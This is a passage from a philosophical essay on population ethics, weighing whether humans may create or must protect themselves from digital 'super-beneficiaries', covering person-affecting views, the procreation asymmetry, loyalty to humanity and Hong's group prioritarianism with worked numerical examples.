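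However, the regret for the lizards is harder to dismiss, because we have no stake in their survival. It might be a response to something the four formulas leave out, such as the value of having different kinds of beings in the world. Showing that a belief benefits us doesn't show that it is false. For example, we have an interest in believing that human pain is bad, and that belief is true. The intuitions that support the total view may be biased too, since we may be imagining inhabitants much like ourselves when someone says that two happy worlds are better than one.

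Not all philosophers who study these questions trust the aversion to the Repugnant Conclusion. Sebo cites a paper he wrote with Zuber, Greaves and 26 others for reasons to think that the conclusion is not necessarily repugnant. Accepting it would not commit us to everything else the total view implies. Arrhenius notes that we could still reject the very repugnant version by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

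People who remain unsure might multiply an option's value on each view by the probability that the view is correct. If the total view has a 10% chance of being right, replacing our 100 humans has an expected gain of 9,990 units on that view alone, far more than the 100 units of welfare the humans would have had. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty imply we should spend all our resources on super-beneficiaries, even if we think this probably isn't the best use of them. They find it more plausible that we should reserve at least some for existing humans. Multiplying value by probability also assumes that a unit of value means the same on every theory, and philosophers don't agree on how to compare value across theories.

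## Views that give no weight to creating good lives

The total, average, prioritarian and critical-level views all hold that adding at least some good lives makes the world better. Many people instead agree with Narveson's slogan, which favours making people happy but not making happy people. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality.

Governments already rely on this intuition. When they make roads safer, people who would have died go on to have children and grandchildren. Those descendants will eventually have far more welfare between them than the people who were saved, but Broome points out that economists leave them out when they put a value on road safety. He doesn't think a shortage of resources explains this, because existing people use resources too, and we spend a great deal on keeping them alive.

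If Narveson is right, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, but Shulman and Bostrom derive a duty not to create them only by adding the premise that creating them would harm existing people. To see how much depends on this premise, suppose that a hundred humans can choose among three futures:

| Future | Welfare of each of the 100 humans | Welfare of each of the 100 new beings |
|---|---|---|
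| A: humans create nobody | 100 | – |
| B: humans create the new beings and keep their own resources | 100 | 10 |
| C: humans create the new beings and give them most of the resources | 20 | 1,000 |

Narveson's slogan permits choosing either A or B, because the humans do equally well in both and the new beings' good lives don't count in favour of creating them. It requires choosing A over C, because each human would lose 80 units in C and nothing would offset that loss. So opponents of creation who rely on the slogan have to show that creation would lead to something like C. Agar's argument is one attempt to show this.

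### Which humans would lose

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Whether C is worse for anyone depends partly on when the humans in it live. Creating a vast new population would affect who meets and has children, as climate policy does, and after a few generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed otherwise. A choice can leave future people badly off without being worse for any of them if they would not have existed otherwise. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

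Suppose the new beings took over most of the resources only in 2200. The humans then living at welfare level 20 would be different people from those who would have lived at level 100 if we had created nobody, so our choice would make none of them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on Narveson's principle, we would presumably have no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries if the humans who lost out were future people of this kind. We would still have no duty on this principle to create them.

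How much this matters depends on how fast the new population grows. If digital minds arrive by 2040 and overtake humanity within ten years, as in the median forecasts of Caviola and Saad's survey, many of the losers will be people alive today. But on a strict view, we could avoid the objection if we created the new beings soon and they waited until everyone alive today had died. They could then leave every later human at 20 without harming anybody. It is hard to believe that a delay could make so much difference.

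Strict views have similar trouble with climate change. Shulman and Bostrom observe that these views give us no moral reason to protect future generations from it, and may give us a reason not to if doing so would make us worse off. They think a weaker view might appeal to more people, such as one that gives existing people extra weight but still counts everyone else. In our example, the humans lose 8,000 units in total if we choose C over A, and the new beings have 100,000. If existing people's welfare counts ten times as much, the humans' loss counts as 80,000 and C is still better. A is better only if the multiplier is above 12.5, and doubling the number of new beings would raise that threshold to 25. Any fixed multiplier will therefore fail to protect humans if the new population is large enough.

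### Narrow and wide views

Wide person-affecting views require us to care how well off future people are, even when our choice determines who they will be. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines that we must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare level 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare level 100). Wide views require us to create Bobby, while narrow views permit us to create Amy, since her life would be good and she could not have had a better one.

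The new beings are future individuals too, so a wide view need not restore the objection on behalf of the humans of 2200, even though we would be creating humans at 20 when we could have created other humans at 100. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) develops several theories of this kind, and in a talk on the paper Thomas sketches a wide view that we can apply to our case. On this view, we first count gains and losses to those who will exist whatever we choose. We then compare equal numbers of the individuals whose existence depends on our choice, and ignore any surplus individuals in the larger population unless their lives are bad.

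In 2200, everyone's existence depends on our choice. A contains a hundred humans with a total welfare of 10,000. C contains two hundred individuals with a total of 102,000, or 510 each on average. If we compare the hundred in A with a hundred at C's average, the latter have a higher total, 51,000. This view therefore requires us to choose C and let the new beings have future humans' resources, so it does not protect those humans.

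An example that Thomas discusses suggests a way to avoid this. It doesn't seem objectionable to create a horse with a modest but good life instead of a human who would be better off. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* proposes a person-affecting view that compares future people with their counterparts in the alternative outcome. Thomas notes that such a view could pair humans with humans but not with horses. If it also didn't pair humans with super-beneficiaries, the humans at 20 would have a complaint, because their counterparts would have had 100. But it would be hard to justify not pairing a human with a digital copy of a human mind that differed only in running on a computer.

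Narrow views avoid replacing future humans with happier beings, but they have difficulties of their own. Thornley adds a third option to the choice between Amy and Bobby, which is to create both of them at 10. A narrow view then has to accept at least one of these results:

- We may still create Amy alone at 1, although creating both would be better for her, add another good life and leave them equal.
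- We may create both, although this cuts Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 just to add a mediocre life.
- We must create Bobby alone at 100, so an option that is wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley finds all three implausible. The last seems the easiest to accept, since what we owe people often depends on what else we could have done for them. Giving Amy a life at 1 is harder to defend when we could have given her a life at 10. This explains why she would have a complaint, but it doesn't explain why we should respond by never creating her.

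Wide views have trouble when a choice comes in stages. Thornley argues that these views make it matter whether we carry out a decision by pulling one lever or two, which seems morally irrelevant. Humanity would probably create new beings in many stages, so the problem matters in practice.

Copying also makes it difficult to say who is new. Suppose a digital mind already exists and we run a thousand copies of it. The slogan might give us a strong reason to run them if each copy continues the original's life, because we would be making an existing individual happy, but not if each copy is somebody new. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses Parfit's imaginary cases of people who divide in two to argue that such views either have problems like those of their rivals or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

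### Incomparable, not equally good

Broome shows that neutrality can't mean that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without that person, although that is a natural interpretation. His proof applies to our case as follows.

Suppose that B is exactly as good as A. Now imagine a future B+ that is just like B except that one of the new beings has a welfare of 11 instead of 10. B+ is better than B, since it is better for one being and worse for nobody, so it must also be better than A. But on a strict person-affecting view, B+ can be better than A only if it is better for someone. It isn't better for the humans, who have a welfare of 100 in both futures. The new beings don't exist in A, and most defenders of these views hold that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. So on the strict view, A and B can't be equally good.

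On this view, B can't be better or worse than A, because it is neither better nor worse for anyone. The two must be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome's example of incomparability comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. These options involve such different values that perhaps neither was better. If so, they weren't equally good either, because a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better posting in the army, would not have made it better than the other.

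The same proof applies when super-beneficiaries replace humans who have not yet been born. On a strict view, the resulting world would not be better than ours, but there are no grounds for calling it worse either, so the view doesn't support the common feeling that humanity's disappearance would be a loss.

### Greedy neutrality

Incomparability causes a more serious problem when we compare B with C. Both contain the same two hundred individuals, but C has much higher total welfare. Even someone who cares most about the worst off should prefer C, because the lowest level of welfare rises from 10 to 20. Suppose, then, that C is better than B. B is not worse than A, since creating the new beings was neutral. Then C is not worse than A either, because if it were, B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A.

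Yet in C every human has lost four fifths of their welfare. The only other difference from A is that the new beings exist, which was supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should together make things worse, but here they don't. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can swallow up the badness or goodness of other changes.

This badly damages the case against creation, whose defenders fear C and hoped to use neutrality to condemn it without weighing the new beings' happiness against the humans' loss. Instead, creating the new beings cancels the badness of that loss. The problem gets worse as the new population grows, because the more two populations differ, the less likely it is that we can compare them. Broome gives the example of global warming, which will kill tens of millions of people but also change how many people are ever born. If the change in births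 is neutral, he says, global warming as a whole is probably neutral too, which he finds absurd.

He concludes that we have to give up the intuition as a claim about goodness. There can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person is neutral, and adding a life above that level improves the world. This is close to the critical-level view, on which C is better than A in our case unless the critical level is above 920.

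A range of critical levels doesn't help opponents of creation much either. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* explains that, on these views, one population is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 50, C is better than A. If it runs from 0 to 1,500, A and C are incomparable. C is worse than A only if the whole range is above 920, but then most lives we would call wonderful make the world worse.

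Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends neutrality and denies that greediness is unacceptable. On his account, two outcomes are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. If this applies to A and C, one person may prefer a world of prosperous humans and another a world of blissful new beings without either making a mistake. This makes greediness seem less mysterious, but it only permits opponents of creation to prefer A and doesn't give them an argument that everyone else should.

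### What we would owe the new beings

Broome suggests that the intuition might survive as a claim about our responsibilities, like the common view that a couple may decide against having a happy child. This version again permits either A or B if those are the only options. Between A and C, we ought to choose A, because the humans would have a complaint about C and nobody would have a complaint about A. But once the new beings exist, Narveson wants us to promote their happiness too. They would gain 99,000 units if we moved from B to C, while the humans would lose 8,000, so we may owe it to the new beings to choose C.

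Someone who foresees this has a reason to choose A at the start, even though B is worse for nobody. The humans would be content with B, but they expect that creating the new beings would oblige them to move to C. Thomas points out that the relation "ought to choose over" is often not transitive on views like this, so comparing options in pairs may not tell us which are permissible when all three are available. He does find it compelling that an option should be permissible if no other option beats it. Here A is the only such option, because C beats B and A beats C.

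The Harm Minimization View, which Thomas examines, gives a more definite answer. It counts someone as harmed if another available option would have been better for them, and it treats nonexistence as zero. On this view, we should choose the option with the least total harm to those who exist in it. A contains no harm, C contains 8,000 units of harm to the humans, and B contains 99,000 to the new beings, because each has 10 and could have had 1,000. So the view requires A, and it makes B look far worse than C, even though everyone in B has a good life.

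A case from the philosopher Jacob Ross, which Thomas discusses, shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Adam can live alone with a welfare of 10, share the world with Eve at 20 each, or suffer at −200 so that Eve can have 100. Sharing the world at 20 each is obviously best. But under the Harm Minimization View, he should live alone, because Eve could have had 100 instead of 20. Thornley calls this "the problem of backfiring complaints", a name borrowed from Joe Horton. Eve's complaint that her life could have been better leads us to prevent that life, which does her no good. Similarly, the new beings' complaint about B can't be a reason to choose A for their sake.

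This objection does not answer the humans' fear of C, because that fear concerns their own welfare and not the new beings'. But the fear depends on predicting that humans would owe C to the new beings and that they would do what they owed. The first prediction is false if people may keep what belongs to them even when others would benefit far more from it.

Horton has raised a similar puzzle about rescues, which he calls the all or nothing problem. Suppose a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one seems wrong because you could save the other without sacrificing anything more. Horton argues that these claims together imply that if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save neither.

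In *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing*, Theron Pummer answers that saving one child is wrong but conditionally permissible. If you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. We could likewise say that B is wrong but permissible for people who aren't going to choose C. This defence of B is awkward because it is available only to people who won't give the new beings what those beings are owed. People who intend to do what is right later must still choose between A and C.

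In other ways, B is easier to defend than saving one child in Horton's case, because moving from B to C would make the humans much worse off. A is also easier to defend than doing nothing in the rescue, which leaves two children dead. So we have less reason to condemn B than to condemn saving one child, but also less reason to prefer B to A than to prefer saving one child to saving neither.

Humans might be able to make B permissible by ruling out C before they create anyone, for example by arranging to settle the new beings where human resources could never reach them. Only A and B would then remain, and the slogan permits either. If the new beings later complained that humans had ruled out C, the humans could reply that they would otherwise have chosen A. Ruling out C would therefore not have made the new beings worse off.

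An agreement among humans to keep their resources is a weaker safeguard, because C remains possible and the new beings still have much more to gain from it than the humans have to lose. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish whether a compromise is attractive before creation from whether enforcing it afterwards is permissible. Humans could say that they agreed to create the new beings only on these terms, but the new beings never agreed to them. Similarly, a couple might be willing to have a child only if they could first sign a contract committing it to a lifetime of unpaid service. Most people would think the child had no duty to honour the contract, even if its life was worth living and it would not otherwise have existed.

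But the contract takes away the child's freedom, while B might only leave humans with wealth they already had. An agreement made beforehand therefore seems more likely to justify unequal wealth than denying the new beings their basic rights. Even then, it would have to outweigh a gain of 990 units for each new being.

### Why only bad lives might count

Complete neutrality about new lives is hard to accept, because nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable. Many people therefore accept the asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones just because they would be good. The asymmetry is difficult to explain, because if a child's future misery is a reason not to have the child, the child's future happiness would seem to be a reason to have the child.

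Johann Frick argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. His *Making people happy, not making happy people* (2014) rejects the idea that well-being is something for us to promote, with more of it always being better. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020) compares creating people to making promises. If I promise to help you move house, I have a reason to help you, but I have no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. If I know that I would break a promise, I have a reason not to make it.

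We can state the idea as a single requirement that anyone we create should have a good life. We meet it if we create a happy person or nobody, and violate it if we create a miserable person. The choice between A and B depends on how good the lives must be. If new beings need only have good lives, both options meet the requirement. If they must have the best lives we can give them, B violates it and A doesn't, which brings back the problem of complaints that backfire.

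Aaron (2022) argues that analogies like the one with promises fail. If I never make you a promise, you usually miss nothing by my not keeping it, whereas a good life contains much that is valuable to the person who lives it. A defender of Frick can reply that nobody misses a life that never begins. *Against conditional beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Frick confuses reasons that concern individuals with reasons that apply only if those individuals exist. Someone could care about a possible child for its own sake and see that as a reason to create it. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticise his account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

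In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain a different asymmetry, on which a miserable existence is worse for someone than never existing, but a happy existence is not better. He builds on a similar asymmetry about early death and appeals to conditional goods, so defenders of the asymmetry need not rely on Frick's analogy with promises.

### When good lives offset bad ones

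If only bad lives count, it may be wrong to create any large population. Thomas imagines creating three people, two with welfare 10 and one with welfare −1. The Harm Minimization View forbids this, because the person at −1 has a complaint and nobody has a complaint if we create no one. Any large population, human or digital, will probably contain some bad lives, so the view tends to favour extinction. Even a small risk of a bad life can rule out creating someone. Suppose a new person will have welfare 100 unless a tossed coin lands on its edge, in which case she will have −1. If we had to minimise expected harm, it would be wrong to create her.

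Thomas therefore leans towards a version of the asymmetry on which good lives can offset bad ones. It permits us to create a group if its members' lives would be good on average, but never requires us to. He explains this with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that only justify it. Self-defence, for example, can justify hitting an attacker without requiring it. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer similarly holds that happiness in new lives gives us a permitting reason to create them, while suffering gives us a requiring reason not to.

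Shulman and Bostrom describe views on which we have no duty to fill the future with happiness but must make sure that its total welfare doesn't fall below zero. If the future would otherwise contain a million more units of suffering than of happiness, we could make up the difference by creating a thousand super-beneficiaries with 1,000 units of net happiness each. So even someone who saw no value in good lives as such might have a strong reason to create super-beneficiaries.

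If good lives can justify creating bad ones, they might also justify making existing people worse off. Thomas calls a version of the asymmetry hard if it forbids creating good lives whenever this lowers the average welfare of those who exist independently of our choice. A typical soft version permits it as long as total welfare doesn't fall. In our case the total rises from 10,000 in A to 102,000 in C, so the soft version permits C even though each human loses 80 units. Opponents of creation need the hard version, or something close to it.

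Thomas says many theorists favour the hard version. The philosopher Melinda Roberts, for instance, thinks that if we can either feed a starving child or create an extra happy child, we ought to feed the starving one. Thomas finds this somewhat persuasive, but wonders whether our reaction depends on other things, such as the power we would have over the starving child. He does not decide between the hard and soft versions.

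The hard version also applies to human descendants. It implies that if the present generation would be even slightly better off letting humanity die out, it would be wrong to let humanity continue, however good the later lives would be. Someone who would accept a small sacrifice for future humans, but not for new beings who would gain just as much, needs a reason to treat the two differently.

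## Whether humans may favour humanity

A mother watching a school race may hope that her daughter wins, even if she knows that another child would enjoy winning more. She is taking her daughter's side rather than judging which result would be best overall, so she hasn't misjudged it. People who don't want to create beings with more moral weight than us may feel the same way about humanity. They could accept that a world of super-beneficiaries would be better than a human one and still prefer the human one because it is ours.

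If the aversion is loyalty of this kind, nobody can refute it by arguing that replacing humans would improve the world. Persson's charge that opponents of post-persons are biased is also somewhat weaker, since a loyal person admits that she favours her own side and denies only that this is wrong. But loyalty has limits, and the mother who cheers for her daughter may not trip up the other children. Defenders of humanity therefore have to show that we may be loyal to our own species and that this loyalty permits us to refuse to create others.

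### Williams and the human prejudice

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published in 2006, after his death. Critics such as Peter Singer call favouring humans "speciesism" and compare it to racism and sexism. According to a summary on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page, Williams says this comparison rests on a deep misconception that involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

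Williams thinks the critics wrongly imagine a neutral standpoint from which humans might turn out to matter no more than other animals. The universe doesn't care about anything, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. Our activities can matter only from our own point of view, and from there it usually makes a large difference whether a creature is human. So someone who rescues a person before a dog doesn't need a false belief about humanity's place in the cosmos. "It's a human being" can be a reason for her, much as "she's my daughter" can. Christopher Grau notes that Williams thought "humanism" was a more revealing name for this attitude than "speciesism".

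Williams also imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post about aliens more intelligent and more moral than we are, raises this question only for the unlikely case in which they turn out to be malevolent and attack. Choosing a side is easy in that case, but harder in Williams's, because his aliens might be right about what would be best. He warned that hopes of self-improvement come dangerously close to self-hatred when we want to justify every aspect of humanity's hold on the world.

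Critics of human privilege don't need a cosmic point of view, even if there is none. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people who side with animals and deny that humans are more important also judge from the human point of view, just as Williams does when he sides with humans. That leaves him defending a form of group loyalty, and he needs to explain which group loyalties are acceptable.

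In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau defends Williams against several complaints by Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, roughly the disputed view that people have reason to do only what connects with something they already care about. On this view, a human who cares nothing about digital minds may have no reason to help them, but a committed racist may likewise have no reason to help people of other races.

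Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like believing in racial supremacy. They say that before claiming a special privilege for humans, we should reflect on similar positions, once popular and now discredited, that people used to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals.

Racists have usually relied on false beliefs about other people's abilities or character, whereas someone loyal to humanity could know all the facts about digital minds. But a racist who gave up his false beliefs and said he was simply loyal to his own race would still be wrong to stop other people from voting or owning land, because loyalty doesn't entitle anyone to deny others what they are owed. If digital minds already existed, loyalty might permit us to leave our money to other humans, but not to treat digital minds as property.

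Declining to create digital minds denies nobody anything, so loyalty can justify it more easily. The history of governments trying to control which kinds of people are born is still relevant. In the twentieth century, several governments sterilised people they considered inferior. This wronged living people by leaving them unable to have children, and we could decline to create digital minds without wronging anyone in that way. But the programmes were also wrong because they expressed contempt for a whole kind of person. Someone who refuses to create digital minds because she despises them has a similar fault, but someone who refuses because she wants human life to continue does not.

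### Reasons that only humans have

Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) gives a more specific account of what a loyal human might want to protect. It opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human capacities far beyond their present potential. Its central idea is species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that lack value for members of another (definition quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). For example, growing old alongside one's friends may be a great good for humans but mean nothing to minds that don't age. Agar concludes that we have a strong reason to remain human.

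Shulman and Bostrom read him as also giving us a "human-relative" reason to oppose creating posthumans with more moral status, power or potential for well-being than we have. Such a reason applies to humans but not to everyone. A human could have good reason to oppose creating posthumans, and a posthuman could have equally good reason to be glad to have been created, without either being mistaken. Fans of opposing football teams are in a similar position.

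Species-relativism works better against becoming posthuman than against creating posthumans. If I value growing old with my friends, I lose something when I stop ageing, but not when someone else lives differently. To oppose creating posthumans, Agar also has to claim that they would crowd out human ways of life. That may be true if they share our planet and its resources, but not if they live in the remote colony described earlier.

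It is also unclear who counts as human for this purpose. In 2014, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles that Shulman and Bostrom use to test how we treat digital minds. Under these principles, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of (substrate non-discrimination) or only in how they came into existence (ontogeny non-discrimination).

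Suppose a dying woman has her brain scanned, and a computer then runs a mind that functions just as hers did and has the same experiences. The substrate principle implies that this mind has the same moral status as she had. If a laboratory built an identical mind from scratch, the ontogeny principle would imply that it has that status too. Under these principles, a digital mind does not count for less just because it runs on silicon or because engineers designed it.

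They don't rule out loyalty, though. A father who spends more on his own son than on the boy next door doesn't think the other boy has a lower moral status. Someone could likewise accept both principles and still favour humans. But if she favours them for Agar's reason, she should include the woman's digital copy, which would value the same experiences as other humans do. If she excludes the copy because it has no human body, she is no longer protecting a way of life, and Savulescu's objection that species membership is arbitrary becomes much harder to answer.

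Most digital minds might be nothing like this copy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some may differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so our duties to them may differ from our duties to humans without objectionable discrimination. A mind that can't feel lonely, for instance, has no claim to company. But they don't think this justifies giving less to a being whose status is higher than ours or whose needs are morally weightier, since those differences increase its claims.

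### Bargaining power and social ties

Contractarians hold that moral rules are the terms people would agree to, given what each can offer or withhold. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories of this kind would entitle humans to a large share of resources if humans had much more power than digital minds.

Suppose that humans and digital minds could share 100 units of resources by cooperating. Without an agreement, humans could take 80 and digital minds would get nothing. One simple solution gives each side what it could get alone and divides the remaining 20 equally, so humans get 90 and digital minds 10. Digital minds would get far more welfare out of each unit, but this doesn't affect the split, so super-beneficiaries can't claim everything just because they turn resources into welfare more efficiently.

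But the same rule would give humans only 10 units if digital minds became the stronger side. Shulman and Bostrom say that contractarianism of this kind comes "perilously close" to holding that might makes right. It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power. It would let us do almost anything to digital minds we had built to be helpless, and let powerful ones do the same to us. A contractarian who foresaw this would have a prudent reason not to create powerful digital minds, but that reason would be fear of what they would do to us rather than any right of ours to come first.

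We could also favour humans, without claiming that they are superior, on the grounds that we owe more to those who share our communities and social lives than to distant strangers. People who think it is right for states to spend most of their aid on their own citizens presumably need some principle like this. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds may also become part of our social lives, as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. We may then have closer ties to them than to distant humans. Someone who has relied on the same digital assistant for thirty years might owe it more than she owes a person she will never meet.

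If we expect digital minds to become our colleagues and friends, closeness is a poor reason for treating them as outsiders when we decide whether to create them. They have no ties to us before they exist, so a principle based on closeness favours only humans at that point. But a couple deciding whether to have a baby have no ties to the baby yet either, and they can still foresee that they will love it. Closeness gives us no reason to object to the remote colony. That objection would require loyalty to the species itself, which is the kind of loyalty most open to comparison with racism.

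### Group prioritarianism

Hong wants to justify humanity's survival without appealing to loyalty. He assumes, as many defenders of replacement do, that only welfare has value and that what we ought to do depends only on the consequences. His theory, group prioritarianism, applies the prioritarian idea to groups, so that a benefit counts for more when it goes to a worse-off group.

In one of Hong's examples, we can either set up a reserve where 100 polar bears would each have 5 units of welfare a year, or destroy their habitat to build a shopping mall that would give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall would produce 1,000 units a year and the reserve only 500, but many people would think it worse to build the mall. They might say that biodiversity has a value of its own. Hong's explanation is that polar bears as a group have much less welfare than humans, so each unit counts for more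 when it goes to them.

In a world with only super-beneficiaries and humans, his formula for the overall value is:

*g*(*W*<sub>s</sub>) + *g*(*W*<sub>h</sub>)

Here *W*<sub>s</sub> is the total welfare of the super-beneficiaries, *W*<sub>h</sub> is the total welfare of the humans, and *g* is a prioritarian function such as the square root. The more welfare a group already has, the less an extra unit for that group adds to the value of the world.

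Suppose that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans do from the same resources. Humans get *x* per cent of all resources and have welfare *x*, while super-beneficiaries get the other *y* per cent and have welfare 1,000*y*. If *g* is the square root, we want to choose the split that makes √(1,000*y*) + √*x* as large as possible. At the best split, moving a tiny amount of resources from one group to the other makes no difference, so an extra bit must add as much value in either group. This gives

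√1,000 / (2√*y*) = 1 / (2√*x*), so *y* = 1,000*x*.

Humans should get about 0.1% of resources and super-beneficiaries about 99.9%. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the human share would fall to about 0.01%.

If *g* is the natural logarithm, which flattens out faster, the value is ln(1,000*y*) + ln(*x*), which equals ln(1,000) + ln(*y*) + ln(*x*). The efficiency of super-beneficiaries now adds only the constant ln(1,000), however we divide the resources. Extra resources add value at a rate of 1/*y* for super-beneficiaries and 1/*x* for the other group, so the best split is 50 to 50, no matter how efficient super-beneficiaries are.

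Humans therefore get either a thousandth of all resources or half of them, depending on a choice of function for which Hong gives no independent argument. The square root gives humans very little protection. Giving them their ideal share instead of nothing raises the value of the world only from about 316.2 to 316.4, or 0.05%. In Hong's example of a world with enough resources for 100 humans, the square root doesn't save anyone, because 0.1% of the resources would support only a tenth of a person, and replacing the last human would raise the value from about 315.6 to 316.2. With enough resources for eight billion humans, though, 0.1% would support eight million.

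### The strong group-affecting principle

Hong's formula, oddly, seems to imply that we could improve the world by oppressing people. He illustrates this with baldness. Suppose everyone belongs to one group with a total welfare of 1,000. Using the square root, the value of the world is about 31.6. Now suppose the others start to oppress bald people slightly, so that the two become separate groups with totals of 499 and 500. Total welfare has fallen to 999, but the formula now gives a value of about 44.7.

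Hong avoids this result with his strong group-affecting principle, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable, so creating a new group never makes the world better. The principle resembles the strict person-affecting view, but applies to groups instead of individuals. Hong adapts Narveson's slogan to say that we are in favour of making groups happy but neutral about creating happy groups.

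The principle gives us no reason to create super-beneficiaries, since they would be a new group. It also gives us no reason not to create them, because a world with humans and super-beneficiaries is incomparable to a world with only humans. Hong's theory mainly concerns how to share resources once both groups exist, so it doesn't show that we should refuse to create super-beneficiaries.

Hong's principle also fails to condemn the oppression that led him to adopt it. If a world in which people have turned the bald into a separate, oppressed group is incomparable to ours, it is neither better nor worse. Hong admits that this is unsavoury and considers a weaker principle, on which harm to groups is one important consideration among others, such as total welfare. That would let us condemn the oppression of the bald because it lowers total welfare. But replacing humans with super-beneficiaries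 would raise total welfare enormously, so the weaker principle might allow it.

Hong prefers the strong principle "in the interests of humanity". This honestly explains his preference but only weakly supports the principle, because someone who doubts that humanity should survive at such a loss of welfare has no reason to choose a theory of value for humanity's benefit. Hong hoped to do without loyalty to humanity, but it seems to have influenced his choice of theory.

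The principle might undermine his claim that replacing all humans would make the world worse. If a world of super-beneficiaries no longer contains the human group, it is incomparable to a world with both groups. Hong could reply that humans who have already lived still count as members, so the group never disappears. That would fit his view that a group's past welfare matters, but this view has its own problems.

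Suppose that Asim, an Egyptian, and Brandon, who is not Egyptian, are equally well off, and we have one chocolate bar to give away. On Hong's theory, who should get it may depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived. If a golden age gave Egyptians more total welfare than everyone else, we should give the bar to Brandon. Parfit raised a similar objection to the average view, which implies that ancient Egyptians' welfare could make it wrong to have children today. Hong replies that his own theory never makes it bad to benefit Asim or to have happy children. He also thinks that history should matter, because reparations for past oppression may be due even after the victims' descendants have caught up.

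Taking history into account could also work against humans. If past welfare counts, newly created super-beneficiaries would begin as the worse-off group, because billions of people have already lived and the new beings would have no past. They would then have priority over us even apart from their efficiency. They would lose that priority only when their total welfare exceeded all that humans had enjoyed throughout history.

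### Which groups count

Group prioritarianism is also very sensitive to how we divide beings into groups. If each individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes a standard view such as the total view. Both favour replacing humans. Hong suggests that only groups whose membership helps explain large differences in welfare matter, which would include super-beneficiaries but not people whose surnames begin with K.

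Hong considers a group made up of everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob. Nobody thinks we should give people priority for belonging to it, and Hong says this judgment is enough to rule it out as a group that matters. He compares his method with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Lewis used judgments about which counterfactuals are true to work out which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Hong uses judgments about which distributions are better to work out which groups matter. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't already think that humans deserve a share of their own.

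Even if humans count as one group, super-beneficiaries may count as many. With the logarithm, the best split gives every group an equal share. If designers made 99 very different kinds of digital mind, each with its own level of welfare, humans would get 1% of resources instead of 50%. Hong doubts that we could make every ten super-beneficiaries a new group, since we would have to treat each group completely differently. But if some digital minds differ from one another more than humans differ from cats, their design might be enough to make them separate groups.

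Hong's last test is a case he calls "Neglect the masses". The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals. The Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and together they have much more welfare than the Few. We can use a rare resource either to double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or to create one more member of the Few, whose life would be just okay. If *g* flattens fast enough and the Masses are numerous enough, the theory favours creating the extra royal.

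Neither of Hong's two functions has this result if the new royal's welfare is less than the Few already have in total. With the logarithm, doubling a group's welfare always adds about 0.69, and adding one okay life to the Few adds less than that. A function would have to flatten out faster than the logarithm to have this result. But the logarithm has a milder version of the same problem, because it makes a 2% gain for the Few better than a 1% gain for the Masses. If the Few have 100 units and the Masses have a billion, two more units for the Few would be worth more than ten million more for the Masses.

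Hong suggests measuring each group's welfare with a variable-value view, so that a vast number of barely good lives would not give the Masses such a high total. Alternatively, he would accept the result. He says we are the Few compared with insects, and a theory that always favoured the Masses might require us to give insects everything. But a theory that always favoured the Few would be just as bad for us, because we are the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries. He regards his own theory as a reasonable middle ground, and says sacrifices must be made for human survival.

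### How many people share the aversion

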